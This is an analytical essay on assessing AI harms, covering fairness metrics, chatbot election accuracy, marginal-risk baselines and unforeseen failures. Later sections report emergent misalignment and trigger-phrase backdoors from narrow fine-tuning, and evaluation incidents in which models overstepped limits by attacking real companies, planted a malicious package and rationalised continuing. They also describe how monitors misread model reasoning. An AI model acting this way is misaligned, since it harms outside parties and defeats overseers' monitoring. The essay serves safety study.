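### Two fair measures that conflict

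Suppose a government uses a model to look for fraud in 1,000 benefit claims from each of two groups. Half the claims in group A are fraudulent, as are a fifth of those in group B. The model has the same precision for both groups (80% of the claims it flags are fraudulent) and misses the same share of the fraud (20%).

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claims | 500 | 200 |
| Fraudulent claims flagged | 400 | 160 |
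| Honest claims | 500 | 800 |
| Honest claims flagged | 100 | 40 |
| **Share of honest claims flagged** | **20%** | **5%** |

An honest person in group A is four times as likely to come under suspicion as an honest person in group B. Nobody designed the model to do this. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the formula that forces it:

$$\text{false positive rate} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-\text{precision}}{\text{precision}} \times (1-\text{miss rate})$$

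Here *p* is the base rate, the share of claims that are fraudulent. The formula gives a false positive rate of 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 20% for group A and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 5% for group B. Only the first term differs between the groups, so their false positive rates must differ if their precision and miss rates are equal.

The designer can shift the inequality from one measure to another but not remove it. If the designer raised group B's false positive rate to 20% and kept the miss rate the same, the model would flag 160 honest claims along with 160 fraudulent ones, and precision would drop to 50%. If the designer lowered group A's false positive rate to 5% and kept precision the same, the model would catch only 100 of that group's 500 frauds. All three measures can be equal only if the groups have the same base rate or the model never flags an honest claim.

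Chouldechova was writing about a dispute over COMPAS, a program that scores how likely American defendants are to reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have a high-risk score. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk score was equally reliable for both groups. Both claims were correct. In the data, which came from one Florida county, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years. If precision and miss rates were equal for both groups, the formula would give a false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for black defendants. The actual gap was wider because COMPAS also missed fewer of the black defendants who reoffended.

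More data would make all these rates more precise, and might show that the base rates are wrong, since official records include only the offences that came to light. But it could not show which measure defines fair treatment, because fairness is, in Chouldechova's words, "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". A judge wants "high risk" to mean the same thing for every defendant, while a defendant who would never have reoffended wants the same chance of a correct score as anyone else.

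Even people who agree on a measure need a cut-off. In American employment law, a hiring process looks discriminatory if it selects any group at less than 80% of the rate of the most successful group. Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, point out that this figure comes from legal tradition and that nobody has evidence that it captures unfairness better than 70% or 90% would. An AI tool that accepts 20% of one group and 15% of another has a ratio of 75%, which fails at a cut-off of 80% but passes at 70%. Tests of such tools also have a statistical problem. In the studies that Wilson and colleagues reviewed, researchers reported three quarters of the results without any estimate of how much they might vary. More data would solve that problem, but people would still have to decide where to put the cut-off.

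### What counts as a bad answer to a voter

Before the American midterm elections of November 2026, several organisations measured how well chatbots answer election questions. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) reports a June test of six chatbots on questions about ten states, done for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies disinformation. A nonprofit commissioned a larger test of seven AI products, and Innovating for the Public Good's *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (2026) gives results from an October sample. Forum AI also ran a test, and its figures are taken from Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026).

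| Test | What counted as a failure | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Forum AI | Inaccuracy, bias or poor sources | 90% |
| Forum AI | At least one factual error | nearly 36% |
| de la Fuente and colleagues | Incomplete, outdated or inaccurate | 29% |
| de la Fuente and colleagues | Outdated or inaccurate | 12% |
| Innovating for the Public Good | Outdated or inaccurate on a stated fact | 13.9% |
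| Innovating for the Public Good | Could mislead a voter | 5.9% |

Much of the variation arises because the tests used different questions and models in different months. De la Fuente and colleagues also chose states with changing or contested rules, where chatbots are most likely to be out of date. But within each test, the broader definition of failure more than doubled the rate for the same answers.

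The definitions treat missing information differently. De la Fuente and colleagues classed an answer as incomplete if its core was correct but a voter who followed it might have a ballot rejected or miss a deadline. They left these answers out of the 12% that they thought could seriously mislead someone. Innovating for the Public Good counted an answer as misleading if it could make a voter skip a required step. An answer that omits a voter's identity document might therefore be included in its headline figure but not in the 12%. States United Democracy Center, another nonprofit, judged ChatGPT and Google's AI by whether they directed voters to their state's official election website, which they did less than half the time.

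Refusals are harder to classify. Chatbots gave no usable answer to 32% of voting questions in Spanish, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. Innovating for the Public Good lists this as a failing, but its founder, Page Gardner, also says that AI systems that can't get simple facts straight should not provide them, and a system that followed her advice would refuse more often. Suppose one chatbot answers all of 100 voters and misleads six, while another refuses to answer 30 and misleads two. If more than four of the 30 never find the answer elsewhere, the second chatbot leaves more people without the correct answer. Researchers could measure how many never find it, but someone who thinks giving a voter a false deadline is worse than giving none might still prefer the second chatbot.

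The results in the two languages also raise the fairness problem again. In the June test, Google's Gemini gave accurate and complete answers to 84% of English questions and between 60% and 64% of Spanish ones. xAI's Grok scored 66% in English and about 56% in Spanish. Gemini's gap between the languages was more than 20 percentage points and Grok's was about 10, but Gemini still did better in Spanish. Grok is therefore preferable if fairness means equal treatment, and Gemini if it means doing the best for the worse-off group. Gemini's lead in Spanish could be luck, because the test used 150 questions in each language and asked each one once. A longer test would show whether the lead is real, but people could still disagree about which standard of fairness to use.

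People disagree even more about political advice. Yamil Velez, a political scientist at Columbia University, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that chatbots would ideally draw on a curated and verified database of candidates' policies, and that the current tools probably help the more vocal candidates. But he was reluctant to dismiss them, because few voters will spend hours researching their options at the county clerk's office. A chatbot that leans towards well-publicised candidates does harm if the alternative is an impartial adviser, but it may do good if the voter would otherwise recognise only one name on the ballot.

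Some improvements don't require settling these disputes. According to OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), the company added voting information from Democracy Works to ChatGPT in October. Democracy Works compiles this information with state and local officials. The change should reduce the number of outdated deadlines ChatGPT gives, but it doesn't help decide whether a chatbot should help somebody choose a candidate.

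### Companions and jobs

Researchers have also measured some of the effects of talking to chatbots for company. In 2025 Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues from MIT and OpenAI published a trial in which 981 people used ChatGPT daily for four weeks. Those who used it most tended to be lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. The researchers had randomly assigned the type of chatbot and the kind of conversation but not the amount of use, so lonely people may simply have used it more. A better trial could reduce that uncertainty, but it is less clear what to make of dependence. Someone who would be upset to lose a chatbot might have an unhealthy attachment, or might have found something that helps.

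In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) found this kind of dispute in interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast. Eugenia Kuyda, the founder of the companion app Replika, argued that conversational AI can reduce loneliness and that measurement can make it better at this. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman was concerned about AI's growing presence in relationships because he values real human contact more. He doubted that comfort from an artificial partner was the good that the measurements were meant to capture, though he did not challenge the measured reductions in loneliness.

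Better measurement might do little to settle the dispute. Suppose a large, careful trial finds that after six months with a companion app, people report being a fifth less lonely because of it, and spend one fewer evening a week with friends. Kuyda and Huberman could agree on these numbers, yet she could call the app a success and he could call it a loss.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and the investor Ray Dalio both expect AI to eliminate jobs. Altman expects the transition to lead to a richer society and sees no cause for concern, while Dalio wants governments to treat it as an emergency. They disagree partly about facts that will become clear in time, such as whether the gains will spread and whether displaced workers will find new work without help. They also disagree about what society owes the people who lose out. If automation makes nine people $100 richer and one person $300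 poorer, the average gain is $60. Altman could accept that result as progress, while Dalio could still want to compensate the tenth person first.

### Where the disagreements come from

To compare these arguments systematically, Koçak and colleagues had several language models break each guest's reasoning into its premises, including unstated ones, and pair optimistic arguments with pessimistic ones on the same topic. Where the conclusions conflicted, they had the models look for the premises responsible. The table shows the main sources of disagreement. Most of the other disagreements are about definitions.

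| | Human extinction | Jobs | Relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs whose conclusions conflict | 82% | 37% | 26% |
| **Source of the disagreement** | | | |
| What causes what | 40% | 38% | 42% |
| Forecasts | 26% | 48% | 11% |
| Present facts | 19% | 8% | 7% |
| Values | 11% | 7% | 33% |

Two thirds of the disagreement about extinction came from causes and forecasts. This supports treating loss of control mainly as a matter of uncertainty, because both sides regard extinction as a catastrophe. An earlier project that brought opposing experts together for months reached the same conclusion. Values mattered much more in the debate about relationships, and in three quarters of the pairs the optimist and the pessimist could both have been right. For example, one might say that AI companions comfort isolated people and the other that they are no substitute for friends.

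Values also came up more often in the arguments about relationships, making up about a quarter of the premises. Their share of the disagreement was higher, at 33%, but the sample was small enough for chance to explain the difference. The largest category can also include disputes over definitions. "AI companions displace relationships" is worded as a causal claim, but its truth depends on whether a bond with a companion counts as a relationship.

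The method may understate the role of values in general. Speakers left more than 40% of their value judgements unstated, and the models had to infer them. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196, but they did not check the later sorting of disagreements. The choice of podcast also matters, because people who have lost their jobs to automation might talk more about what they are owed and less about forecasts than the guests did.

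### "Is this safe?" and "Is this worse than now?"

Velez's question about the alternative also applies to dangerous abilities. Developers increasingly assess marginal risk, the harm a model adds to what is already available, rather than the total harm expected from AI. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) lists several possible baselines: human performance, the world at an earlier date such as 2023, the company's own previous model, or a competitor's model. The control group in the Active Site trial could use the internet but not AI, so the baseline was the world before chatbots. A trial that gave the control group the previous year's models would have measured how much the newer models added to those, and would probably have found a smaller effect.

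There is a good case for judging an AI model by how much danger it adds to what already exists. Added danger is usually easier to measure than total danger, and measuring it can reveal precautions that achieve nothing. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) makes this argument about models that anyone can download. If such a model only copies abilities that are already cheap and easy to get, it adds very little danger, and withholding it would protect hardly anyone.

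The trouble comes when the baseline moves. Suppose that each of ten releases adds 10% to the hazard left by the one before. The company can truthfully describe every release as a minor change. By the end, the hazard has grown by a factor of

$$1.1^{10} \approx 2.6$$

After another ten releases it would be 6.7 times the original level. Real increases would vary, and a release that helped defenders might reduce the hazard. But a rule that allows any rise below, say, 15% would never stop this series, while a comparison with the starting point would show the growth. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns of exponential growth for this reason, and calls repeated comparison with a developer's own last open release "a slippery slope". *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* says developers are inconsistent about which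 baseline they use, and recommends that they state it.

A company can also make a large increase in hazard look small by dividing it among several releases. A single release that raised the hazard by 61% might cause alarm, but five successive releases that each raised it by 10% would produce the same increase. A post on the forum LessWrong, *marginal risk is bs*, raises this objection and adds that several companies may be doing this at once. If ten developers each add 1% a month, the hazard more than triples in a year.

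One reader replied to the post with a calculation about human extinction, using figures meant only as an illustration. The reader assumed that three developers each had an 80% chance of building an AI that could kill everyone, and that the first such AI had a 90% chance of being misaligned enough to do it.

| Developers | Chance that someone builds it | Chance of extinction | Added by the last developer |
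|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 72% | 72 points |
| 2 | 96% | 86.4% | 14.4 points |
| 3 | 99.2% | 89.3% | 2.9 points |

The reader is right that the marginal risk from one developer can be far less than a third of the total, but this is also the best argument against relying on marginal risk. Each of the three developers can say that its own withdrawal would reduce the danger by less than three percentage points. These reductions add up to less than nine points, yet if all three withdrew, the danger would fall from 89% to zero. The three assessments together therefore leave out some 80 points of the danger.

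By October 2025, at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks referred to marginal risk relative to competitors, according to Williams and colleagues. OpenAI's framework allowed the company to relax its safeguards if a rival released a model with similarly dangerous abilities and weaker protection. OpenAI promised to do so only if the overall risk would not meaningfully increase, to announce the change, and to remain more protective than the rival. These conditions are reasonable but hard to verify, because companies struggle to assess even their own models and don't know all of a rival's safeguards.

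The conditions also suit some harms better than others. If one freely available model gives out a dangerous recipe, a second may make little difference. But a second chatbot that gives bad advice to users in a mental health crisis reaches new people, and the harm grows with the number of users. Williams and colleagues doubt that an airline could persuade a regulator to accept weaker safety measures by pointing out that a competitor had killed more passengers.

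Comparing each release with the last can work if the rule allows no increase in risk. European transport regulators require a new system to be, overall, at least as good as the existing one. Under that rule, the tenth release could not be worse overall than the starting point. British nuclear regulation instead limits the total risk. Ziosi and colleagues report that a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable. If a hazard began at one in 20,000 and grew by 10% with each release, the eighth release would take it past the upper limit.

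Regulators of AI can't simply copy these limits, because they have no reliable figure for the total risk. Assessing marginal risk doesn't always avoid this problem. Murray and colleagues note that loss of control has no baseline without AI to compare with. For biological or cyber misuse, a marginal claim can come closer to risk in the strict sense, even while the total remains uncertain, but it is not necessarily the right claim to act on. A company deciding about one product naturally asks whether it would make things worse than they are now, while the public has to live with all the products and naturally wants to know whether it is safe.

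### Asking the people affected

When experts can't settle which harms matter, they can ask other people. Ziosi and colleagues report proposals to let the public help decide how much risk is acceptable, for example through panels that represent different interests. They also find that systematic methods for involving affected people are limited or little used, despite evidence that involving them leads to fairer ways of framing a problem.

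In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans what rules a chatbot should follow, then trained a model on principles drawn from their answers. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes on one another's proposals. The organisers identified two groups with different patterns of opinion and built the principles from statements that had broad support in both. About half of the ideas matched Anthropic's own principles, but the public version put more emphasis on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities. In tests, the model showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's principles and did about as well in language and mathematics.

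The experiment showed that public input can shape a working model, but it was designed to find agreement. The principles excluded statements that divided the two groups, though these statements matter most when people dispute what counts as harm. A model trained this way must still respond when a user raises a divisive subject, and the vote provides no guidance on how to do so.

Stirling and Mayer's method from the dispute over GM crops would preserve disagreements by not averaging participants' scores. Applied to voting questions, it might bring together election officials, Spanish-speaking voters, campaign workers and developers to score several policies, such as answering everything, answering only from official records, or refusing and providing a link. The participants might all favour official records for questions about deadlines but remain split over advice on candidates. A developer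 could then use official records for deadlines and would know what the disagreement over candidate advice was about.

Participation can also be merely symbolic. Ziosi and colleagues cite critics who use the term "pluralism washing" for technical schemes that collect many views without changing who has power over AI. A fair test of any consultation is whether it changed what the company did.

### Whether ambiguity excuses inaction

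Calling a harm ambiguous can give a company or government a reason to do nothing. A firm whose product makes some people dependent could commission study after study, note each time that people disagree about what dependence means, and keep selling the product. Because people may never agree, this delay could continue indefinitely. The danger is greatest when the firm also chooses the terms of the discussion. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, treats heightened marginal risk as one of the features that make a hazard suitable for companies' safety frameworks. A harm to which many products each contribute a little could easily fail to meet that criterion.

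People rarely dispute everything. In the June test, Meta's chatbot twice gave the date of the election as November 4, a day late. That is an error under any theory of harm to voters, and Meta did not need a public consultation to fix it. Doing nothing is also a choice between values. A company that leaves a companion app unchanged during the debate has sided with Kuyda for now, and should have to defend that choice just as Huberman would have to defend a restriction.

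Governments often act on disputed values by adopting a convention. American regulators adopted the 80% cut-off for hiring in 1978 without a settled theory of fairness. The number is somewhat arbitrary, but employers can check their decisions against it and rejected applicants can cite it. A convention works less well when the thing it measures changes quickly. If employers all screen applicants with the same few models, each might pass at 81% while they all reject the same people. The test was not designed to find this harm because it examines one employer at a time.

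## Failures nobody listed in advance

Somebody has at least described the harm that the 80% test misses, but there are other failures that nobody has listed. Nobody can give a current example of one, because naming it would move it from ignorance to another of Stirling's conditions, usually uncertainty. People would then know at least one thing that could happen.

Once someone names a particular failure, it no longer belongs under ignorance. A kind of system, or a setting in which people use it, can still belong there. For example, "An AI agent will delete a company's backups" is a named hazard with an unknown probability, while "We don't know all the ways AI agents can fail when they work for days without supervision" is a claim about ignorance. Good evidence for such a claim includes the novelty of the system or setting, a lack of searching for failures, and how often similar systems have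 surprised their makers.

A past failure can usefully be counted as a surprise if nobody had described it beforehand well enough to look for it or prevent it. If broader descriptions counted, no failure would be a surprise, because somebody has always foreseen that AI will do something harmful. Requiring a prediction accurate to the minute would make every accident a surprise.

### Narrow training, broad misbehaviour

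In February 2025 Jan Betley, Daniel Tan and colleagues published *Emergent Misalignment*, about an effect they had found by accident. They gave GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, extra training on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw without mentioning the flaw. The examples had nothing to do with ethics, politics or the future of AI.

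The trained model wrote insecure code, as expected, but it also gave disturbing answers to questions unrelated to programming. When asked about humans and AI, it sometimes answered that AI should enslave people, and it made dangerous suggestions to a user who was bored. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, while the original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers. On a larger set of questions that the researchers had fixed in advance, the rate was about 6%. The larger set probably gives the fairer estimate, since a short selection tends to favour questions that draw out misaligned answers.

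The team trained other copies of the model on different data to find out what mattered.

| Extra training | Answers to unrelated questions |
|---|---|
| Insecure code, with no reason given | Often misaligned |
| Secure code | Normal |
| Insecure code that the user requests for a class on computer security | Normal |
| Obeying harmful requests | Rarely misaligned |

The security class comparison is the most informative. It used the same code, so bad code alone can't explain the effect. The effect seems to depend on what the code implies about whoever wrote it.

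In another version, the model learned to write insecure code only when the request contained a trigger phrase. It then gave misaligned answers to other questions only when they contained it too. Someone who tested this model without knowing the phrase could have asked thousands of questions and found nothing wrong.

Before publication, the team showed other researchers a list of possible results that included the real ones and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers rated the real results as highly surprising. These ratings are better evidence of ignorance than people's memories of what they expected, because results often seem obvious once people know them. Researchers had discussed for years how a model might learn the wrong general lesson from its training, but that idea was too vague to give anyone a reason to check a coding model for contempt for humans.

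Explanations followed within months. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI split the model's internal activity into patterns that people can often interpret. One pattern was most active on text that quoted morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made a normal model misbehave, and weakening it improved a misaligned one. On this account, a model learns to imitate many kinds of writer from its original training text. A writer who secretly plants security flaws is probably malicious, so a model trained to plant them can easily learn to do so by becoming more like a malicious writer in general.

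In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues produced the same effect by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about sports. Up to 40% of the answers were misaligned, and the effect appeared even in very small models. The group later found it hard to train a model to give bad medical advice without making it misaligned more broadly. They had to penalise changes in its other behaviour, and the narrow misalignment was less stable than the general kind.

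The explanation in terms of characters can be tested, because it implies that other training data typical of a malicious writer should also cause emergent misalignment, as the bad medical advice did. Emergent misalignment now belongs mostly under uncertainty. A developer can measure its rate for one model and one set of questions, but nobody can yet reliably calculate what a new set of training data will do.

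### Security tests that reached real companies

A year later, a failure outside the laboratory surprised several developers. Developers measure a model's hacking ability with "capture the flag" exercises, in which it has to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a secret. A firm called Irregular ran such exercises for several of them. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the instructions told Claude it had no internet access. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew that a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

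On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its models had used a previously unknown software flaw to break out of an isolated test and had then entered Hugging Face's systems. In response, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents. A fourth, from January, turned up in August among runs the first search had missed. The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) covers a similar case at Meta, and The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026) covers three at Google.

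| Model | What it did | How it responded to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional one | Recognised that the company was real and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Put a malicious package in a public software library, where 15 real systems ran it | Kept stating that it was in a simulation |
| Anthropic research model | Looked for other targets and broke into one company's application | Eventually stopped |
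| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task | Anthropic has not yet studied this in depth |
| Google's Gemini | Entered three companies' systems with passwords it had guessed or found | Stopped, according to Google |
| Meta's model, reportedly Muse Spark 1.1 | Exploited a flaw in an outside service and reportedly altered a company's systems | Meta's statement does not cover this |

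Escape from a test was a familiar worry, and what happened at OpenAI fits it well. The developers had also considered internet access, since they told the models there was none, but they had not prepared for the route the Claude models took. These models did not have to break through any barrier. Anthropic had instructed them to attack and told them that they had no internet access, but they found an open connection to real companies. Mythos 5 and, for most of its run, the research model wrote that these companies were part of a simulation. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real but assumed that the exercise included it. The Star reports that a spokesperson for Irregular told Reuters the Meta case was not a "sandbox escape". That is technically fair, but a safety team that had prepared only for sandbox escapes would not have been prepared for this case.

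In a third kind of case, the internet access was deliberate rather than a mistake. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions when the UK's AI Security Institute had given it that access. So by August there were three known ways that much the same harm could happen.

Anthropic concluded in September that the incidents did not reveal a new kind of misalignment. It identified two problems, recklessness and a tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way allowed the task to continue, and had already seen milder forms of both. But its tests before release had never combined mixed signals about whether the setting was real with a task that had no permitted solution. A company can know every part of a failure without ever having considered the combination. If it knows of 20 weaknesses in its models and 20 settings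 in which people use them, it has 400 pairs to consider, and more combinations if three things have to go wrong together.

Anthropic's explanation of the incidents also changed. In July, it thought they were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude had said it was in a simulation. Anthropic then reran Mythos 5 from several points in the incident with stronger evidence that the internet was real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic now says it should not have drawn such strong conclusions about what Claude believed from what Claude wrote.

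The reruns also weakened the most encouraging part of the July account. The research model had stopped by itself, which suggested that newer models might behave better. In Anthropic's reruns, the model usually continued the attack, so the original outcome may have been luck. Google's report that Gemini stopped in all three of its cases is somewhat reassuring, but it doesn't show what Gemini would do if someone repeated them.

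Ordinary testing could easily have missed all this. The first three incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. A reviewer who picked 10,000 of the runs at random would have had about a 65% chance of finding none of the six.

Once Anthropic knew what to look for, it could measure the behaviour by reconstructing the situation in a simulation. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. These rates may overstate how often the behaviour would occur in ordinary use, because the software running the simulation was designed to provoke bad behaviour and because any model that called the setting a simulation was correct.

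The earlier surprise with insecure code helped explain this one, because in both cases a bad habit from training had spread to something much worse. Anthropic had trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 in settings that encouraged reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. This version carried out a simplified copy of the attack on Hugging Face in 38% of runs, while none of the eight ordinary models ever did.

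### Pricing catastrophes that have not happened

Surprises like these do less harm if analysts think of them before they happen. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a permanent process for doing this. The paper contrasts frontier AI with medicines. A new drug may damage the liver, but doctors know what liver damage looks like and mainly need to find out how often it occurs. With frontier AI, analysts can't list everything that might go wrong. Carpenter and colleagues call this "deep ambiguity", though in Stirling's terms it is ignorance.

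Carpenter and colleagues divide catastrophes into those people have observed, those people have only imagined, and those known to God alone (*solus Deus scit*). They want to move events from the third group to the second by deliberately imagining them, because waiting for them to happen is too slow and painful. Relying on history also encourages what Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem, the belief that the worst event on record is the worst that can happen.

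Their proposal is modeled on an exercise that the US Treasury sets for insurers. The Treasury describes a hypothetical terrorist attack, such as a bomb with radioactive material at a named street corner in Atlanta, and the insurers estimate their payouts. For AI, an agency would write a detailed scenario, and a separate community of underwriters, the people who price insurance, would estimate its probability and cost. The agency would combine these estimates with data on real events, publish the result and start on the next scenario.

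To combine them, Carpenter and colleagues use a standard insurance model called a compound Poisson process:

$$X(t) = Z_1 + Z_2 + \dots + Z_{N(t)}$$

Here *N*(*t*) is the number of catastrophes in *t* years, which is random, and each *Z* is the loss from one of them. If catastrophes arrive at an average rate of λ a year and cost ξ on average, the expected loss is λξ a year. For example, a catastrophe that comes once in 50 years on average and costs $50 billion has an expected loss of

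$$0.02 \times \$50\text{ billion} = \$1\text{ billion a year}$$

There is an 82% chance that ten years will pass without such a failure, and an analyst who counted only past events would then estimate the loss at zero. If the analyst knows of some scenarios from other sources and so includes a share π of the expected annual loss λξ, the estimate is too low by (1 − π)λξ. With π at 20% and an expected loss of $1 billion a year, the estimate is $800 million a year too low.

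This result depends on the underwriters being right. Suppose the true rate is one in 500 years, so the true expected loss is $100 million a year. The underwriters' estimate of $1 billion is then ten times too high, and the $200 million estimate from the analyst who ignored most of it is much closer. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that an imagined catastrophe can't be checked against reality, but their treatment of measurement error assumes that errors in estimated losses average out to zero. Errors about frequency could easily all go in the same direction, because every underwriter lacks the same data.

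Exaggeration is also their main reason for keeping the writers and underwriters apart. A writer's job is to make a catastrophe vivid, and someone who has spent weeks on a scenario may start to find it likely. Separate underwriters can admire the scenario and still give it a probability close to zero. The separation matters most when a frightening estimate could lead a regulator to ban or delay a technology. It also matters more at the start, when there are few scenarios, because one inflated estimate moves an average of two much further than an average of 20.

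Separating the writers from the underwriters seems sensible, but the benefit depends on whether the underwriters have a reason for their scepticism. Carpenter and colleagues assume that the underwriters correct their estimates more strongly as the scenario becomes more extreme. Insurers learn their trade from past claims, so they may have the Lucretius problem themselves. If both groups were alarmed, separating them would not help much.

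Carpenter and colleagues want specific scenarios, which make losses much easier to estimate. For example, an insurer can look up the buildings that a bomb on one street corner would damage. But the probability of that exact attack at that exact time is practically zero, as it was for the bag of cash in Critch and Tsimerman's story. Underwriters would have to estimate the frequency of all similar attacks, and somebody has to decide which attacks count as similar. The Treasury's exercise avoids this problem because it is mainly about losses, so it is a precedent for only half of the proposal.

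The scenarios may be more useful than the probabilities assigned to them. Carpenter and colleagues define a useful scenario as one with a turning point, where a different action would have prevented the disaster. A writer asked to imagine a hacking test that goes wrong might well have thought of an open internet connection. The turning point would have been checking the connection before the test began, which is one of the precautions Anthropic now says could have prevented the incidents. People could have seen that this check was worth making without knowing how likely the failure was.

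But criminals could use published scenarios, and a misaligned AI system might avoid the misbehaviour they describe and misbehave in some other way. Carpenter and colleagues therefore suggest keeping some scenarios private, although that would make it harder for others to correct or build on them.

They say the process should continue as long as another scenario is worth the effort of writing and evaluating it. But the value of another scenario depends on how much people have not yet imagined, which the model does not estimate.

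### How much is missing from the list

Statisticians have a partial answer. Alan Turing devised it while breaking German codes in the Second World War, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. If a sample contains *N* observations and *N*₁ of them are of types that appear only once, the chance that the next observation will be of a new type is about

$$\frac{N_1}{N}$$

Take an invented log of 40 AI incidents, sorted into types.

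| Times each type appears | Number of types | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Once | 12 | 12 |
| Twice | 5 | 10 |
| Three times | 2 | 6 |
| Four times | 3 | 12 |
| **Total** | **22** | **40** |

The Good–Turing estimate is 12/40, so there is about a 30% chance that the next incident will be of a type not in the log. Twelve of the 40 incidents are the only ones of their type, so each of them would have been of a type not yet in the log if it had come last.

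This estimate uses a list of known failures to put a number on a claim about ignorance. The number is imprecise because it rests on 40 incidents, and a standard approximation for the margin of error gives a range of about 9% to 51%. The estimate also doesn't measure how harmful the new type would be.

The estimate also depends on what counts as a type. If analysts class all four of Anthropic's incidents as "a model in a badly configured test attacks a real company", no type appears only once and the estimate is zero. If they treat the malicious package, the mistaken identity, the search for other targets and the failure to abort as separate types, the estimate is four out of four, or 100%. More incidents would make the estimate steadier, but analysts would still have to agree on the categories, which is a matter of ambiguity.

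The biggest problem for the method is that models change. It assumes that the next incident comes from the same process as the earlier ones, but a new model changes that process. Suppose half of next month's incidents involve a new model, and 60% of that model's incidents are of types not in the log. The overall chance of a surprise is then 45% instead of 30%, and nobody could have calculated the 60% from the old log.

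Fixing known failures also changes the estimate. If developers had eliminated the three most common types of failure, 12 of the 40 incidents would not have happened. The remaining 28 would still include 12 whose type appears only once, so the estimated chance that the next incident is of a new type would rise from 30% to 43%. The world would be safer, with fewer incidents and no more surprises, but a larger share of the remaining incidents would be surprising.

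The method is therefore most useful for one model in a stable setting. A company that uses an agent to process invoices could classify the agent's mistakes in the same way every week. If the share of mistake types seen only once fell from 30% to 3%, the company would have good reason to think it had seen most of the kinds of mistake the agent makes with invoices. It would have to start again if it replaced the model or gave the agent access to the bank account.

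### Precautions that do not need a list

Stirling's methods for ignorance are meant to work when nobody knows what will go wrong. Monitoring is the most obvious of them, but people usually monitor for particular failures. After the incidents, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts. Software picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents and nothing else as serious, which is reassuring about this kind of failure. But Claude had to review more than two million transcripts for each incident, and the first stage would have missed any failure that left no web address in the transcript. A broader search would catch more unexpected failures but also raise many more false alarms.

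The monitors failed in a way that few people would have listed. One Anthropic monitor, which reads a model's actions and written reasoning, would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident, since it flagged only about 1% of the actions. Like the model, the monitor treated the setting as simulated, because the model had repeatedly written that it was. When Anthropic showed the monitor only the actions, it flagged about half of them. But the monitor needed the reasoning to detect the research model's incident, which it flagged only after the model wrote about the harm it had done.

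Running the monitor both with and without the reasoning would have caught both incidents, which is a good argument for diversity. Each version compensates for a weakness in the other, and nobody has to know beforehand which weakness will matter. Running both takes more computing and produces two sets of false alarms. Two monitors built on the same model may also share weaknesses that removing the reasoning doesn't fix.

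Using different testing firms makes it less likely that all developers have an incident, but more likely that at least one does. According to The Straits Times, Anthropic, Meta, Google and OpenAI have all had incidents linked to the testing firm Irregular, so one firm's mistake affected much of the industry. If a testing firm has a 10% chance of making a serious mistake in a given year, four developers that share one firm have a 10% chance of all having an incident. If each uses a different firm and the mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one has an incident rises to 34%, but the chance that all four do falls to one in 10,000. The expected number of incidents is the same in both cases. Diversity is worth having if four simultaneous failures are much worse than four separate ones, or if the other developers can learn from the first failure in time. Its drawbacks are that few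 firms can run these tests well, and that a shared supplier has to fix a mistake only once.

Being able to reverse an action limits the damage after a surprise. The public software library automatically removed Mythos 5's malicious package in less than an hour. By then, 15 systems had run it, and the model had used stolen credentials to enter a security company's database. Removing the package stopped the harm from spreading but could not undo the harm already done.

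The same is true of AI models, on a longer timescale. If a model runs only on the company's own computers, the company can withdraw it in an afternoon. Once the company has published the weights, it can only warn users and offer a corrected version. This kind of recall works better against accidents than against misuse. If the model turns out to destroy its users' files, most of them will switch to the corrected version, but if it turns out to be unexpectedly good at helping criminals, the criminals will keep the old one.

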